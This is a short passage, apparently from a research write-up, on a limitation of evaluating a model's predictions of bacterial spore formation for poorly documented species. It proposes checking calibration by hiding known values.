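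The main limitation is that accuracy tests need an answer key. In the benchmark's list of 15,256 less documented species, more than 20% have no recorded value for spore formation. Researchers ask a model in order to fill these gaps, but they can't check its answers without searching the literature or growing the bacteria. They have to assume that a rating means the same for these species as for better documented ones. They can partly test this assumption by hiding some known values for the most obscure species that have any, and checking whether accuracy at each rating level is still about the same.
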